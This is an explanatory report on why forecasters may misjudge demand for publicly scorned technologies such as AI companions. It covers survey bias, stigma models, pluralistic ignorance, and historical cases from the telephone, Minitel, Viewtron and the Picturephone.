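# Why forecasters underestimate demand for technologies people publicly disparage

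## What people say they want, what they choose, and what a forecast predicts

Demand for a product is harder to forecast when people speak badly of it, because some of them may use it anyway. AI companions, AI systems that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, are a current example. *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* (Wang and Toscano, 2024) reported that about one in ten Americans aged 18 to 39 was open to having an AI friend. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Elon University, 2026) found that by May 2026, 27% of adult internet users in the United States had used AI for a social or emotional purpose in the previous six months.

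The contrast between these two surveys raises the question of whether people's stated views predict their behaviour, but it cannot show that a forecaster who treated the first figure as a ceiling would have missed badly. In 2024 the pollsters asked people under 40 how they felt about a friend "designed to simulate human interaction and provide emotional support". In 2026 they asked adults of all ages what they had done with chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they counted anyone who had used one for amusement. Only 31% of the people they counted consider their AI a friend, which is about 8% of adult internet users and close to the 2024 figure.

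### Five things a person's viewing habits might tell us

A person's *stated preference* is what they say they want or would use, usually in answer to a question. Their *revealed preference* is what their choices suggest they want. Suppose a man tells his colleagues that a television dating show is garbage, but watches it every night. If asked whether he would watch such a show, he says no, but his choices suggest that he wants to.

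*Latent demand* is how much people would use a thing if nobody thought less of them for using it or admitting to it. It can be larger than the show's current audience. The man's neighbour might enjoy the show as much as he does but never turn it on, because her husband would laugh at her. She has revealed no demand, so a count of viewers leaves her out.

The man's *reflective preference* is what he would choose for himself after calm, informed thought. He might choose to watch one episode a week or none, or he might keep watching every episode and drop his scorn for the show. *Wellbeing* is how well his life goes for him, which researchers measure by mood, loneliness, functioning or life satisfaction. People can choose calmly, with good information, and still end up worse off, so even a perfect record of his reflective preferences would not show whether the show is good for him.

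Economists often treat several of these as the same thing. According to Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, economists usually equate revealed preferences with "normative" preferences, those that represent a person's true interests. The paper lists five circumstances that make this assumption risky: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. Its evidence on passive choice comes from four companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, between 86% and 96% were. An observer who inferred preferences from enrolment alone would conclude that most of these workers did not want to save, or that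 nearly all of them did, depending on which method the company used. The dating-show viewer is in much the same position when a streaming service starts the next episode automatically.

Beshears and colleagues still treat choices as evidence, but they propose considering them alongside other sources, including what people report about their own preferences and what informed people prefer. A stated preference that fails to predict behaviour may therefore be good evidence about something else.

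A demand forecast predicts only use, at the prices and under the social conditions that will actually hold. A forecaster can predict the size of the show's audience exactly without having an opinion on whether anyone should watch. Forecasters also shouldn't simply replace survey answers with latent demand, because if the neighbour's husband is still laughing in three years, a forecast that counts her as a viewer will be too high.

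### How forecasters arrive at a number

The most direct method is to ask people. In the standard question, described in *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012), respondents rate how likely they are to buy a product within a given number of months, on a five-point scale from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". In one study Morwitz cites, between 70% and 90% of market research clients regularly used such measures. Respondents may be reluctant to say they will buy a product that respectable people mock.

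These surveys usually overestimate use, however. Morwitz notes that people who intend to buy often don't, while people who don't intend to buy are more likely to do as they said. A survey can still underestimate total use if the second group is much larger than the first. Suppose ten people out of a hundred say they would use a product. If five of those ten go on to use it, and so do nine of the other ninety, the product ends up with fourteen users. People who said yes were five times as likely to use the product as those who said no, yet the survey still underestimated use, even though nobody concealed anything. An underestimate for a product that few people say they want is therefore weak evidence of embarrassment, until someone compares it with a product that equally few people wanted and nobody scorned.

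*Demand Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2012), a review of which methods have performed well in tests, says that intentions data give unbiased forecasts and need no correction for response bias. It also warns that response error is often large, and worst when the situation is new to the respondent. It says surveys work best when respondents have relevant experience and have planned the behaviour. When a product is novel and has a bad name, respondents lack that experience and often have no plan either, so the advice to leave their answers uncorrected is least safe for the kind of product this report covers. The textbook section *New product forecasting* also says the correlation between intention and purchase is lower for completely new products than for variations on familiar ones.

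Forecasters still have reason to use the surveys. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) compared four ways of forecasting from purchase intentions with a plain extrapolation of past sales, and all four were more accurate for every product examined. The products, which included cars and wireless services, were already on the market and carried little stigma. Even so, a forecaster who ignores what people say because "they always say that" gives up information that has proved useful elsewhere.

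A second method is to forecast from a reference class, a set of similar products whose history is already known. Green and Armstrong recommend having experts each list comparable cases and rate how similar they are, then taking the median outcome of the closest matches. Early results are good. A related procedure forecast the box office takings of 19 unreleased films with errors less than half the size of a regression model's. But public scorn can affect which cases come to mind. Someone who finds the idea of an AI friend pathetic may compare it to novelty toys and failed gadgets instead of messaging apps, which will produce a very different forecast even if they follow the procedure carefully.

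Extrapolation, which carries a past trend forward, seems less vulnerable to users' embarrassment, at least when the figures come from sales or server records rather than users' own reports. But forecasters rarely extend a trend unchanged. When the outlook is uncertain, good practice is to damp the trend towards no change. Green and Armstrong also describe a rule of setting the trend to zero when the forecaster expects a series to move in the opposite direction from its past trend. In tests, this rule cut errors in six-year forecasts by more than 40%, so it is a sensible default. But if a product's use is climbing and the forecaster shares a general expectation that people will soon turn away from it, applying the rule correctly means predicting no further growth.

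That leaves the judgement of a panel, which is usually all there is for an entirely new product. The best-known structured form is the Delphi method, in which between five and twenty experts give forecasts and reasons, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise over two or three rounds. Anonymity protects an expert who privately expects a disreputable product to do well, but it doesn't guard against a belief that the whole panel shares. Panels tend to draw on educated and well-paid people, and in the 2024 survey these people were the most hostile to AI romance. Among adults under 40 without a partner, Wang and Toscano found that more than 80% of those earning $100,000 or more opposed the idea or felt uncomfortable with it, against 64% of those earning less than $40,000. Experts who consult their own reactions, or their friends', would start with too low an estimate for everybody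 else.

Focus groups are worse still. Green and Armstrong advise against using them for forecasts, chiefly because participants respond to what others in the room have said. Averaging several methods usually reduces error because separate mistakes cancel out. But if the same public scorn has lowered the survey answers and the panel's estimate, and biased the choice of comparisons downward, the average will be low as well.

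### What should count as publicly disparaged

It is easy to collect products that people sneered at and then bought. The ones that people sneered at and then ignored are harder to remember, which is why any test of the claim has to pick its cases before looking at how they turned out. Three kinds of record make that possible:

- opinion polls from before the forecast date, in which more people disapprove of the product than approve of it;
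- press coverage from the same period, sampled and rated by readers who do not know the outcome, and mostly hostile;
- stated unwillingness, meaning that more people rule out using the product themselves than say they are open to it.

A reasonable standard is to require any two of these criteria. Unwillingness alone is too weak, because most people would decline a second freezer without thinking ill of freezers. Requiring it in every case would be too strict, because people freely admit to using some products they complain about loudly. There may also be no polls on older technologies.

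When YouGov interviewed 2,000 people for Wang and Toscano between 20 May and 7 June 2024, 57% were uncomfortable with the idea of an AI friend or against it. Another 32% had mixed feelings or were unsure, 10% were open to one, and 1% said they already had one. That 32% matters a good deal to a forecaster, because if even a quarter of them had later taken up an AI friend, they would have added eight percentage points to the 10% who were open to one, nearly doubling that share.

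The 57% also combines two different answers from the questionnaire, "I am not comfortable with the idea and prefer human relationships" and opposition "for ethical or social reasons". Someone who gives the first answer dislikes the product, or at least the thought of having it. That is direct evidence about whether they will use it, though the answer may be mistaken or insincere. The second answer may express a judgement about what such products do to other people. A person can hold that judgement and still use the product without inconsistency, just as a commuter can object to traffic and still drive to work.

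Wang and Toscano asked separately what AI might do to society, and 60% of young adults in lower-income families called it threatening or concerning, compared with 49% in higher-income ones. Yet among people without partners, those on lower incomes were more open to an AI romance. These are group averages, so they do not show that the same individuals held both views. But a forecaster who took worry about AI's effects as a sign of low demand would have ranked the income groups in the wrong order. Similarly, Elon University reports that a majority of the 2026 users expect AI to deepen social isolation, though they use it for company, conversation or amusement.

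### Two claims that need separate tests

The idea that forecasters underestimate demand for disparaged technologies contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that when people disparage a product, they understate how much they will use it. To test this, a researcher needs stated intentions and later behaviour from the same population, concerning the same product, with the behaviour measured by something more reliable than self-report. The researcher also needs a comparison with products that drew equally little interest but were not disparaged, for the arithmetical reason given above. Finally, the researcher needs to check whether the product itself changed in the meantime, because a person who turned down the AI friend on offer in 2024 and took up a much better one in 2026 did not misreport anything.

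The other claim is that forecasters fail to correct for the gap, but they might well correct for it. A firm that has sold disreputable products for decades presumably knows how much to discount its customers' denials. It could even discount them too much and launch something that people disliked and meant to avoid. Forecasts can also be too low when the public has been candid, because a price fell faster than anyone expected or a rival product disappeared. Testing this claim requires dated, published forecasts for products chosen by the criterion above, including those that failed. The researcher then has to check whether the errors lean towards underestimation more than they do for new products that nobody minded being seen with.

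## How public scorn could mislead a forecaster

Suppose a product is free, and let *v* be how much a person would get out of using it if nobody else had an opinion about it. Someone whose *v* is above zero would use it in private. But admitting this to an interviewer brings embarrassment or lost self-respect, a *stigma* we can call *s*. The person would admit it only if *v* is greater than *s*.

Suppose values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 across a population and *s* is 4. Half the population has a value above zero and would use the product in private. Only the 30% with values above 4 admit it. The 20% with values between 0 and 4 would use the product but tell the interviewer they wouldn't.

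Using the product can also carry a stigma, since a husband may walk in or a colleague may glance at the phone. If this stigma lowers the product's value to each user by 2, people with values between 0 and 2 stay away, and actual use is 40%. A forecaster who believed the survey would be ten points too low, while one who ignored it and predicted latent demand would be ten points too high.

More generally, if *c* is the stigma of using the product, the error in the survey is the share of people whose values lie between *c* and *s*. Scorn therefore makes a survey underestimate demand only when admitting to wanting the product carries more stigma than using it. The reverse is probably true of a garish hat, because people can tick a box on an anonymous form without stigma but have to wear the hat in public. If nearly everyone either loves the product or can't stand it, few people are near the margin,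 so even heavy scorn changes few answers.

| Situation | Values run from | Cost of admitting | Cost of using | Say they would use it | Use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorned product, always private | −10 to 10 | 4 | 0 | 30% | 50% |
| Scorned product, sometimes seen | −10 to 10 | 4 | 2 | 30% | 40% |
| Garish hat, anonymous survey | −10 to 10 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 30% |
| Product people sincerely dislike | −14 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

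The bottom row shows why it is hard to correct surveys for shame. Nobody in that row is hiding anything, yet the survey result is 30%, the same as for the two scorned products. A forecaster who has only that figure cannot know whether to add twenty points, ten or none.

### When the cost falls as users multiply

Being one of many users is presumably less embarrassing than being the only one. Suppose the embarrassment of using a product is 6 points when nobody else uses it, and falls by one point for every 10% of the population that does. At launch, only the 20% of people who value the product at more than 6 points use it. This lowers the embarrassment to 4, so use rises to 30%. The embarrassment then falls to 3, and use rises to 35%. Each wave of new users is half the size of the one before, and use settles at 40%, with embarrassment at 2, although nobody likes the product more than they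 did at launch. A forecaster who compared the 30% survey with the first wave would conclude that people had exaggerated their interest, but a few waves later would conclude that they had understated it.

Stronger feedback can produce a tipping point. For example, the stigma of using a product might start at 12 points and fall by four points for every 10% of the population that uses it, until it reaches zero. If a free trial attracts 8% of the population, the stigma is still 8.8 points and only 6% want to carry on, so use drops to 2% and then to zero. If the trial attracts 12%, use climbs to 14%, 18%, 26%, 42% and finally 50%. The product and people's tastes are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because of the size of the trial.

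Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, traces cascade models to Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling, who imagined people choosing an option only if enough others had chosen it. Very small differences in how many others each person requires can lead to very different outcomes.

*Preference falsification* is expressing a preference in public that differs from the one a person would express in a secret ballot. The economist Timur Kuran applied the idea to revolutions in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). In his model, people gain reputation from siding with a popular party but suffer for compromising their integrity. Those who most dislike the regime defect first, and each defection makes the next one easier. In one example, an opposition movement loses all its support if people expect it to have less than 20%, and grows until everybody backs it if they expect it to have more.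 Kuran likens the leader of such a movement to an entrepreneur who knows only that a new product has potential and discovers the demand curve as the market unfolds.

Kuran's main case is Iran, where a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure sixteen months before the monarchy fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah would go. But part of the evidence that Iranians had been hiding their opposition comes from accounts they gave after the revolution, when it was prudent to claim early dissent. Kuran acknowledges this and argues that such accounts make a revolution look more inevitable than it was. The same caution applies when people say, after a product has become common, that they secretly wanted it all along.

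The comparison with revolutions is also limited, because a revolution needs people to declare themselves, whereas people can use an app alone for years without telling anyone. Use can then grow while public opinion stays hostile. But if nobody sees the users, their numbers don't reduce the embarrassment, and the feedback never starts. More users could even increase the embarrassment if they alarm parents or employers. Suppose the embarrassment starts at 1 point and rises by a point for every 10% of the population that uses the product. At first 45% of the population would be willing to use it, but use settles at 30%.

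### Mistaken beliefs about what others think

People's reluctance to be seen with a product depends partly on what they believe others think of it, and they may be wrong. *Pluralistic ignorance* is a group's shared misjudgement of its own members' attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, describes an early example from Daniel Katz's survey of American college students. Most white fraternity members told Katz they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out because they believed most other members objected.

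According to the review, such errors arise in two main ways. People may hear mostly from an unrepresentative minority with strong opinions, or they may see everyone behaving alike and assume that the others, unlike themselves, are sincere. For example, if ten people at a dinner laugh at the idea of an AI friend and three of them have one, each of the three might think nobody else there does.

Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, put this into a formal model. Compared with doing nothing, the utility of adopting a new behaviour is

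*b* − *c* + *k*₁*y* + *k*₂*ỹ*

where *b* is the material benefit, *c* the cost of acting, *y* the person's own attitude, and *ỹ* their belief about the average attitude of others. The weights *k*₁ and *k*₂ say how much the two attitudes matter. For someone who believes that others disapprove, *ỹ* is negative, and the last term acts as an extra stigma cost. Pluralistic ignorance can arise in this model even if nobody lies or stays silent, simply because beliefs about others change more slowly than private attitudes do. A forecaster who relies on the public's sense of its own opinions could therefore be misled by perfectly candid people.

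The evidence is mixed on whether correcting a mistaken belief reduces the stigma that rests on it. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* studied 3,653 adults in 11 countries and found that people in every country underestimated how common concern about the climate was. Telling them the true figure had little effect, apart from slightly increasing their willingness to voice such views. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers and found that corrections generally do change beliefs, but large changes in behaviour often appeared only in studies that measured it immediately afterwards. These findings give reason to doubt that scorn will collapse as soon as people learn how many others use a product, although hearing a statistic is a weaker experience than finding out that three friends have an AI companion.

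### Six explanations for a low forecast

In the model above, the gap between answers and behaviour comes from shame in reporting, a form of *social desirability bias*, which is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. If that is the cause, the gap should shrink when people can answer in private. A researcher can test this by randomly assigning some people to an interviewer and others to an anonymous form. If the form cuts *s* from 4 to 1, the share who say they would use the product rises from 30% to 45%. The form won't change the answers of people who are ashamed to admit the wish even to themselves, so shame isn't entirely ruled out if the gap stays the same.

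*Indirect questioning*, or asking people what others do, is another way to avoid making them confess. It works to the extent that people judge others by themselves. In a 1931 study by Katz and Floyd Allport, students who admitted to more cheating also estimated that more of their fellow students had cheated. But people may underestimate how common a habit is if everyone hides it, and they will overestimate it if they share a stereotype that everyone else is addicted. Researchers who use indirect questions therefore need some way to check whether people know what others do.

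Forecasters may also go by their own taste. The *false consensus effect* is the tendency to see one's own choices as more common and less odd than the alternatives. In *The “False Consensus Effect”*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Sixty percent agreed. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%. Those who refused also drew stronger conclusions about the character of a person who agreed than about that of a person who refused. A forecaster who would never want an AI friend may likewise see the people who use one as odd, and so presumably few.

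The same results also show pluralistic ignorance, an error in the group's average estimate, which can occur alongside false consensus, a correlation between what people choose and what they think others choose. On average, the students asked to advertise Joe's estimated that about 56% of their peers would agree, when 70% had agreed. For "Repent", the average estimate was 43%, when 50% had agreed. So these students underestimated how many of their peers would do something mildly embarrassing. There were only 40 students for each sign, though, and people imagining others' choices may not fully account for the effect of an experimenter asking for a favour in person.

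It's unclear how far this applies to ordinary media use. When Ross and colleagues asked another 80 students about their habits, traits and expectations, everyday activities were the only category with no significant effect. Students who watched 30 hours of television a month estimated that 49% of students did, while those who didn't estimated 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A researcher can test whether forecasters are projecting by asking if they use the product and checking whether their answers predict their forecasts. That alone would not show whose forecasts are wrong, because users may know more about the product. Enthusiasts can project too. The students who agreed to wear a "Repent" sign estimated that 64% of others would agree, which was too high.

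Even among marketers, more than 70% project their own preferences onto consumers, according to the American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect*. It summarises experiments by Walter Herzog, Johannes Hattula and Darren Dahl, in which trying to ignore one's own preferences reduced the bias when those preferences were firm but increased it when they were vague, as they often are for new technologies. *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences*, by Hattula, Herzog and colleagues, found that managers relied more on their own tastes when they imagined themselves as the customer.

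Some people sincerely scorn a product and use it anyway. One reason is a *self-control problem*, which means consuming more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. A man might value an evening of dating shows at −3 when he considers it at breakfast, but at 3 when he is tired that night. He sincerely tells an interviewer that he won't watch, and then he does. He would give the same answer on an anonymous form. Unlike a viewer who is only embarrassed, he might pay for a device that locks the television at nine. Offering such a device could therefore help identify people like him, but it would miss those who don't foresee their lapses, since they have no reason to buy it.

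Another reason is a *collective trap*, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that nobody used it. Suppose all of a teenager's friends are on an app that she dislikes. Being on it with them is worth −3 to her, and being the only one left out is worth −8, so she joins. If the app disappeared for everyone, she would be at 0. She would therefore have to be paid at least 5 to leave alone, but would pay up to 3 for everybody to leave together. This combination distinguishes the trap from a self-control problem, because someone with a self-control problem would pay to leave alone. If an interviewer had described the app to her before any of her friends joined, she could have truthfully said that she didn't want it.

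A survey can also be accurate when people answer it and go out of date afterwards. In the case with 40% use, a better version of the product that adds 2 to everyone's value raises use to 50%. Use also rises to 50% if the product stays the same but the scorn fades and the stigma of using it falls from 2 to 0. A researcher can tell the two apart by asking a new sample the original question, with the original description of the product. If people still turn down the old version but want the current one, the product has changed. If they now accept the old version too, they or the norms around them have changed.

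Alternatively, scorn may have nothing to do with the error. Forecasters who underestimate a technology in general will underestimate its respectable uses as much as its embarrassing ones. The clearest test is to compare forecasts for different uses of the same technology. If a panel's forecasts of chatbot use for companionship and for writing letters are both too low by a third, there is no difference between the errors for scorn to explain.

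These explanations can be true at the same time, even of one person, who may be ashamed of a habit and also want to quit it. Existing research does little to separate them. Bursztyn and Yang conclude that most study designs cannot distinguish between the main theories of misperception, because several predict the same patterns.

### When scorn predicts low use

People often speak badly of a product because they dislike it, and people who dislike a product mostly don't use it. In those cases, scorn is good evidence that *v* is low. The stigma of using the product may keep others away too. Without further information, a forecaster should probably expect a product with a bad reputation to be used less than one with a good reputation.

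Treating scorn as a sign of hidden demand can make forecasts worse. Suppose 30% of people say yes in a survey about each of ten products. Eight are like the sincerely disliked product in the table, and 30% of people will use them. The other two are like the scorned product that people use in private, and 50% will use them. A forecaster who accepts every survey is wrong about two products, with an average error of four points across the ten. A forecaster who adds twenty points every time is wrong about eight, with an average error of sixteen. This split is invented, and if it were reversed, adding twenty points would produce the smaller average error. But without some independent evidence of shame, a forecaster has no grounds for assuming the reversed split rather than the original one.

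Social pressure can also make people look keener than they are. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes research by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller in which students at an American university rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking than they believed the average student was. A forecaster who asked those students what their peers wanted would have overestimated demand for alcohol.

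People often overestimate what others want. *Overestimating Others' Willingness to Pay* (Frederick, 2012) documented this bias in the prices people expect others to pay. *From teddy bears to iPhones, we overestimate what others will pay for* (2011), a summary of that research, reports an average overestimate of 40%, with the bias appearing among both MBA students and summer picnickers in Boston. The bias disappeared when people expressed value in effort instead of money, such as the number of pencils they would sharpen to get something. This suggests it might not affect forecasts for a free product.

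Later work makes this less certain. *Overestimating the Valuations and Preferences of Others* (Jung, Moon and Nelson, 2020) found across 12 studies with 17,594 participants that people overestimate others' valuations and preferences more broadly. Participants overestimated how much others would pay for things, how much they would enjoy them and how long they would wait for them (Young, 2020, *We consistently overestimate how much other people will enjoy or pay for stuff*).

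Participants made the same kind of error about unpleasant things, thinking that others would pay more than they would themselves to avoid a sleepless night or a plate of jalapeño peppers. Jung and colleagues suspect that people recognise their own mixed feelings but imagine that other people's are simpler. If so, forecasters could err in either direction about a scorned product. A forecaster who finds an AI friend mostly creepy and slightly appealing would expect others to find it just creepy and would underestimate demand, while one who finds it mostly appealing would overlook other people's reservations and overestimate it. The bias shrank significantly when the researchers prompted people to consider how much preferences vary. Forecasters could do this by estimating separately how many people would love, tolerate or refuse the product before settling on a total.

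## Past forecasts that were too low, and those that were too high

Many stories tell of a technology that experts mocked and the public then adopted, but few include enough records to show that a forecaster was wrong. A usable case needs a dated forecast or business plan, evidence from the time that people scorned or admired the product, and a measure of how much people later used it. Several of the best-known cases lack one of these, which limits the conclusions they can support.

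### Social calls on the telephone

For about fifty years, the American telephone industry told its customers not to chat. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, argues that the telephone's promoters saw it as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed people would use it the same way. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he said that companies used notices in telephone directories to tell customers to be functional and quick, then get off the line.

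The industry knew that customers were ignoring this advice. In 1909, according to Smithsonian Magazine, a phone company manager surveyed calls and found, with disapproval, that 30% were "idle gossip", lasting 7.5 minutes on average. If the other calls averaged two and a half minutes, gossip took up more than half of the time people spent on the phone. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko recounts in *Content is Not King* (2001) that, at around the same time, a study for the city of Chicago recommended charging customers by use to reduce "useless calls".

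AT&T, which dominated the industry, changed its mind about social calls in the 1920s. Fischer gives two main reasons. Cars, which people used largely for fun, were spreading much faster than telephones, and managers with backgrounds in marketing and journalism had replaced those from the telegraph business. One of the new leaders told a private conference that suppressing social calls had been like carmakers telling customers not to drive on Sundays.

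Fischer says the telephone companies always knew that customers gossiped, so a better survey would not have helped them. They classed this demand as misuse. They also had a financial motive, because a customer on a flat monthly rate could occupy a line for an hour without paying extra. The Chicago study's remedy was to charge by use, which suggests that the complaint was at least partly about price.

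The case is an incomplete test of forecasting. The notices are good evidence of scorn, but they don't predict how many calls people would make. According to a 1920s account in NCpedia's *Primary Source*, Americans went from fewer than 8 million telephone conversations a day in 1900 to 70 million in 1926, but these figures don't separate social calls from business ones. The scorn also came from the sellers. Nobody seems to have recorded customers saying they wouldn't chat and then chatting, so the case can't show that people understate their own demand.

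### The Minitel

In 1978 two French civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, wrote a report urging their president to invest in networks that combined computers with telephones. One result was Télétel, a national service that people reached through a small terminal called the Minitel. According to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998), the project was supposed to provide as much public and commercial information as possible, along with services that would "contribute to improving democracy and citizenship". Its flagship service was an electronic telephone directory.

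Early official documents hardly mention conversation between users, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg notes in *From Information to Communication*. In a trial at Vélizy, the project team set up a messaging system for feedback, but households used it for general discussion. In 1982, hackers turned the technical support function of an information service called Grétel into a chat service. Other companies copied it under names such as Désiropolis and Sextel, and strangers used these services for pseudonymous, often erotic, conversations. In the summer of 1985, hundreds of thousands of people switching between chat services crashed the national data network, knocking banks and government agencies offline. By 1987, Feenberg reports, messaging accounted for 40% of the hours of domestic traffic.

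The OECD's figures are similar. In 1987 people spent 2 million hours a month on "personals", close to half of all consumer use. Opposition members of parliament denounced these services, and the telecommunications minister, Gérard Longuet, said it was immoral to spend billions in public funds on a network so that a few chat operators could "enrich themselves shamelessly".

The scorn came too late for this to be a good example of hidden demand for something disreputable. The planners of the late 1970s had barely considered chat of any kind, so there is little reason to think that distaste for erotic chat lowered their estimate of it. By the time politicians were condemning the services, anyone could see the traffic figures. Feenberg instead blames the planners' belief in a coming "information age", which led them to expect households to want data.

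The condemnation may also have had some effect. The government introduced a code of conduct and new rates, and companies blocked the main consumer number from office terminals. Personals fell from nearly half of consumer use in 1987 to 35% of consumers' time in 1988 and 27% in 1992, excluding the directory. They were still the largest consumer category, but a forecaster who had extended the mid-1980s trend, assuming that people always ignore moral criticism, would have guessed too high.

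The Minitel's planners overestimated how many households would take the terminal and underestimated how much of its use would be conversation. They expected every telephone subscriber to have one eventually, and the telephone company gave terminals away to make that happen, but in 1997 only 22% of French homes had one. The free terminals probably also helped the chat services, since curious people could try them and pay only for time online. Prestel, the British equivalent, required users to buy a decoder for their television and had only 76,000 subscribers after five years.

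### Newspapers on the television screen

American newspaper companies made a similar bet but did not give away the terminals. In October 1983 the publisher Knight-Ridder and AT&T launched Viewtron in Miami, a *videotex* service that sent text and simple pictures over a telephone line to a screen at home. Customers had to pay between $600 and $900 for a terminal, $12 a month, and $1 an hour for the telephone line (Poynter 2003). A year later Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers. Knight-Ridder closed it in March 1986, having spent more than $50 million.

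In 1981 Business Week reported that hundreds of companies were confident videotex would be big business by 1990. A 1983 study by the consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton predicted that by the mid-1990s home information systems would be a $10 billion business and electronic shopping would be worth $50 billion to $60 billion. Such predictions frightened newspaper owners. The Los Angeles Times' *Old Demons at Bay* describes their relief at the shutdown of the service that many had said would make newspapers obsolete.

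The company behind Viewtron misjudged what subscribers would do as well as how many there would be. In the Shorenstein Center's 2013 interview *Roger Fidler*, Viewtron's first director of design recalls that the company built the service around news because it assumed news would be the main attraction. Subscribers said in interviews that they mainly wanted news, but the company's tracking suggested that e-mail, chat, auctions and games mattered more to them. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a direct comparison of what people said with what they did. The difference is in the direction that social desirability bias would predict, since following the news is more respectable than playing games.

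Fidler's account calls for caution, though, because a rival service, Times Mirror's Gateway in southern California, found the opposite. Gateway's managing editor, writing in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994), says that news ranked first in both surveys and usage figures for paying subscribers, and that the company increased the news budget as a result. Fidler was speaking some thirty years after the event, and Gateway's editor had run a newsroom, so neither is an ideal source. The two services may also have differed. Gateway's subscribers complained that it offered little personal contact, which would have limited how much they could use it for conversation.

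Few subscribers stayed with Gateway, which lost about 60% of its customers each month. At that rate, only about six of every hundred people who signed up would remain after three months. Subscribers who left complained about the price, the keypad and the blocked telephone line. Viewtron, however, grew in its final months, after it began selling to people who already owned a computer. It went from about 3,000 subscribers to more than 20,000 in half a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). This suggests that the cost of the equipment had deterred people who would have liked the service.

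### Do planners underrate conversation?

Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T Labs when he wrote *Content is Not King*, offers an explanation for several of these cases that doesn't depend on embarrassment. He argues that planners habitually overrate content, meaning material that professionals prepare for large audiences, and underrate communication between individuals. In 1832, newspapers made up as much as 95% of the weight of American mail but no more than 15% of postal revenue, because letter writers paid for the system. Around 1900, people in Budapest could subscribe to a service that read news over the telephone for 18 forints a year, while an ordinary telephone line cost 150. In 1997, American telephone companies took in $256 billion, about four times as much as the film industry.

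Some of his examples concern uses that carried little or no stigma. In 1967 Lawrence Roberts, who was planning the computer network that grew into the Internet, called messages between users "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". E-mail soon became the application the network's users cared about most. Mobile phone companies later put their hopes in a system for delivering published content to handsets. The system disappointed them, and they were surprised by how popular text messages became. In Britain the number of texts rose ninefold, from 159 million in the second quarter of 1999 to 1.42 billion in the second quarter of 2000.

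In the usual account, consultants told AT&T in the early 1980s that there would be about 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000, when the United States alone turned out to have more than 100 million. The forecast is known mainly from later retellings, but if they are roughly right, it was too low by a factor of more than a hundred, for a product whose main drawbacks at the time were its weight and price.

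The spending figures in Odlyzko's argument are open to question. Businesses provided about two thirds of telephone revenue, and households spent more on content than on telephone service, $133.5 billion against $85.4 billion. Odlyzko replies that content companies must spend much of their income on making the content, whereas nearly all telephone revenue pays for carrying calls. This is a good answer to his question of who will pay for the Internet's cables, but it doesn't help much in showing what people at home prefer, because households paid the $133.5 billion regardless of who received it.

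His predictions test the theory, with mixed results. He expected people to download films and music as files and play them later, with content making up a small part of Internet traffic and streaming an even smaller part. Streaming video instead became the largest part of that traffic. He was more accurate about mobile phones, where he expected that true wireless broadband would not arrive until the fourth generation of networks. He could also fairly say that traffic is a poor measure of value, as the 1832 newspapers illustrate.

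Both Odlyzko's theory and a theory based on embarrassment predict that forecasts for an erotic chat service will be too low. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would need products that are either scorned or used for conversation, but not both. Pornographic films are scorned content, so embarrassment should make forecasts for them too low, while Odlyzko's theory implies that planners would, if anything, expect too much demand. A respectable new way to talk to relatives, such as the one AT&T tried to sell, should produce the opposite pattern.

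### Products that people praised or mocked and then didn't use

The Picturephone was a telephone with a camera and a screen. AT&T exhibited it at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in three cities, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. In 1970 the company began offering sets for homes and offices, starting in Pittsburgh. It predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. Digital Trends puts the 1975 forecast at 50,000 sets in 25 cities but gives the same figure for 1980. The service peaked at about 500 subscribers. AT&T had spent about $500 million, and NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* describes the product as the first major market failure of the Bell System, AT&T's telephone network.

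Noll (1992), in *Anatomy of a failure*, concludes that neither technology nor cost had much to do with the videophone's failure. Noll, who had done market research at AT&T, thinks the picture added little to an ordinary call and may have made it worse for some users. But a 2004 paper by Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs, cited in *Our love affair with the videophone*, lists price among the causes, along with a weak economy and the fact that nobody wanted to buy a videophone when nobody else had one.

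People reacted favourably to the Picturephone, but *Anatomy of a failure* reports that they didn't want to use it themselves. The man who calls a dating show garbage but watches it every night does the opposite. Praising an invention is easy and makes a person seem modern, so a forecaster who believed the praise would have been too optimistic. The case is also a problem for Odlyzko, because the Picturephone was for conversation and planners badly overestimated demand for it. He could answer that people already had a way to talk and were declining only the picture.

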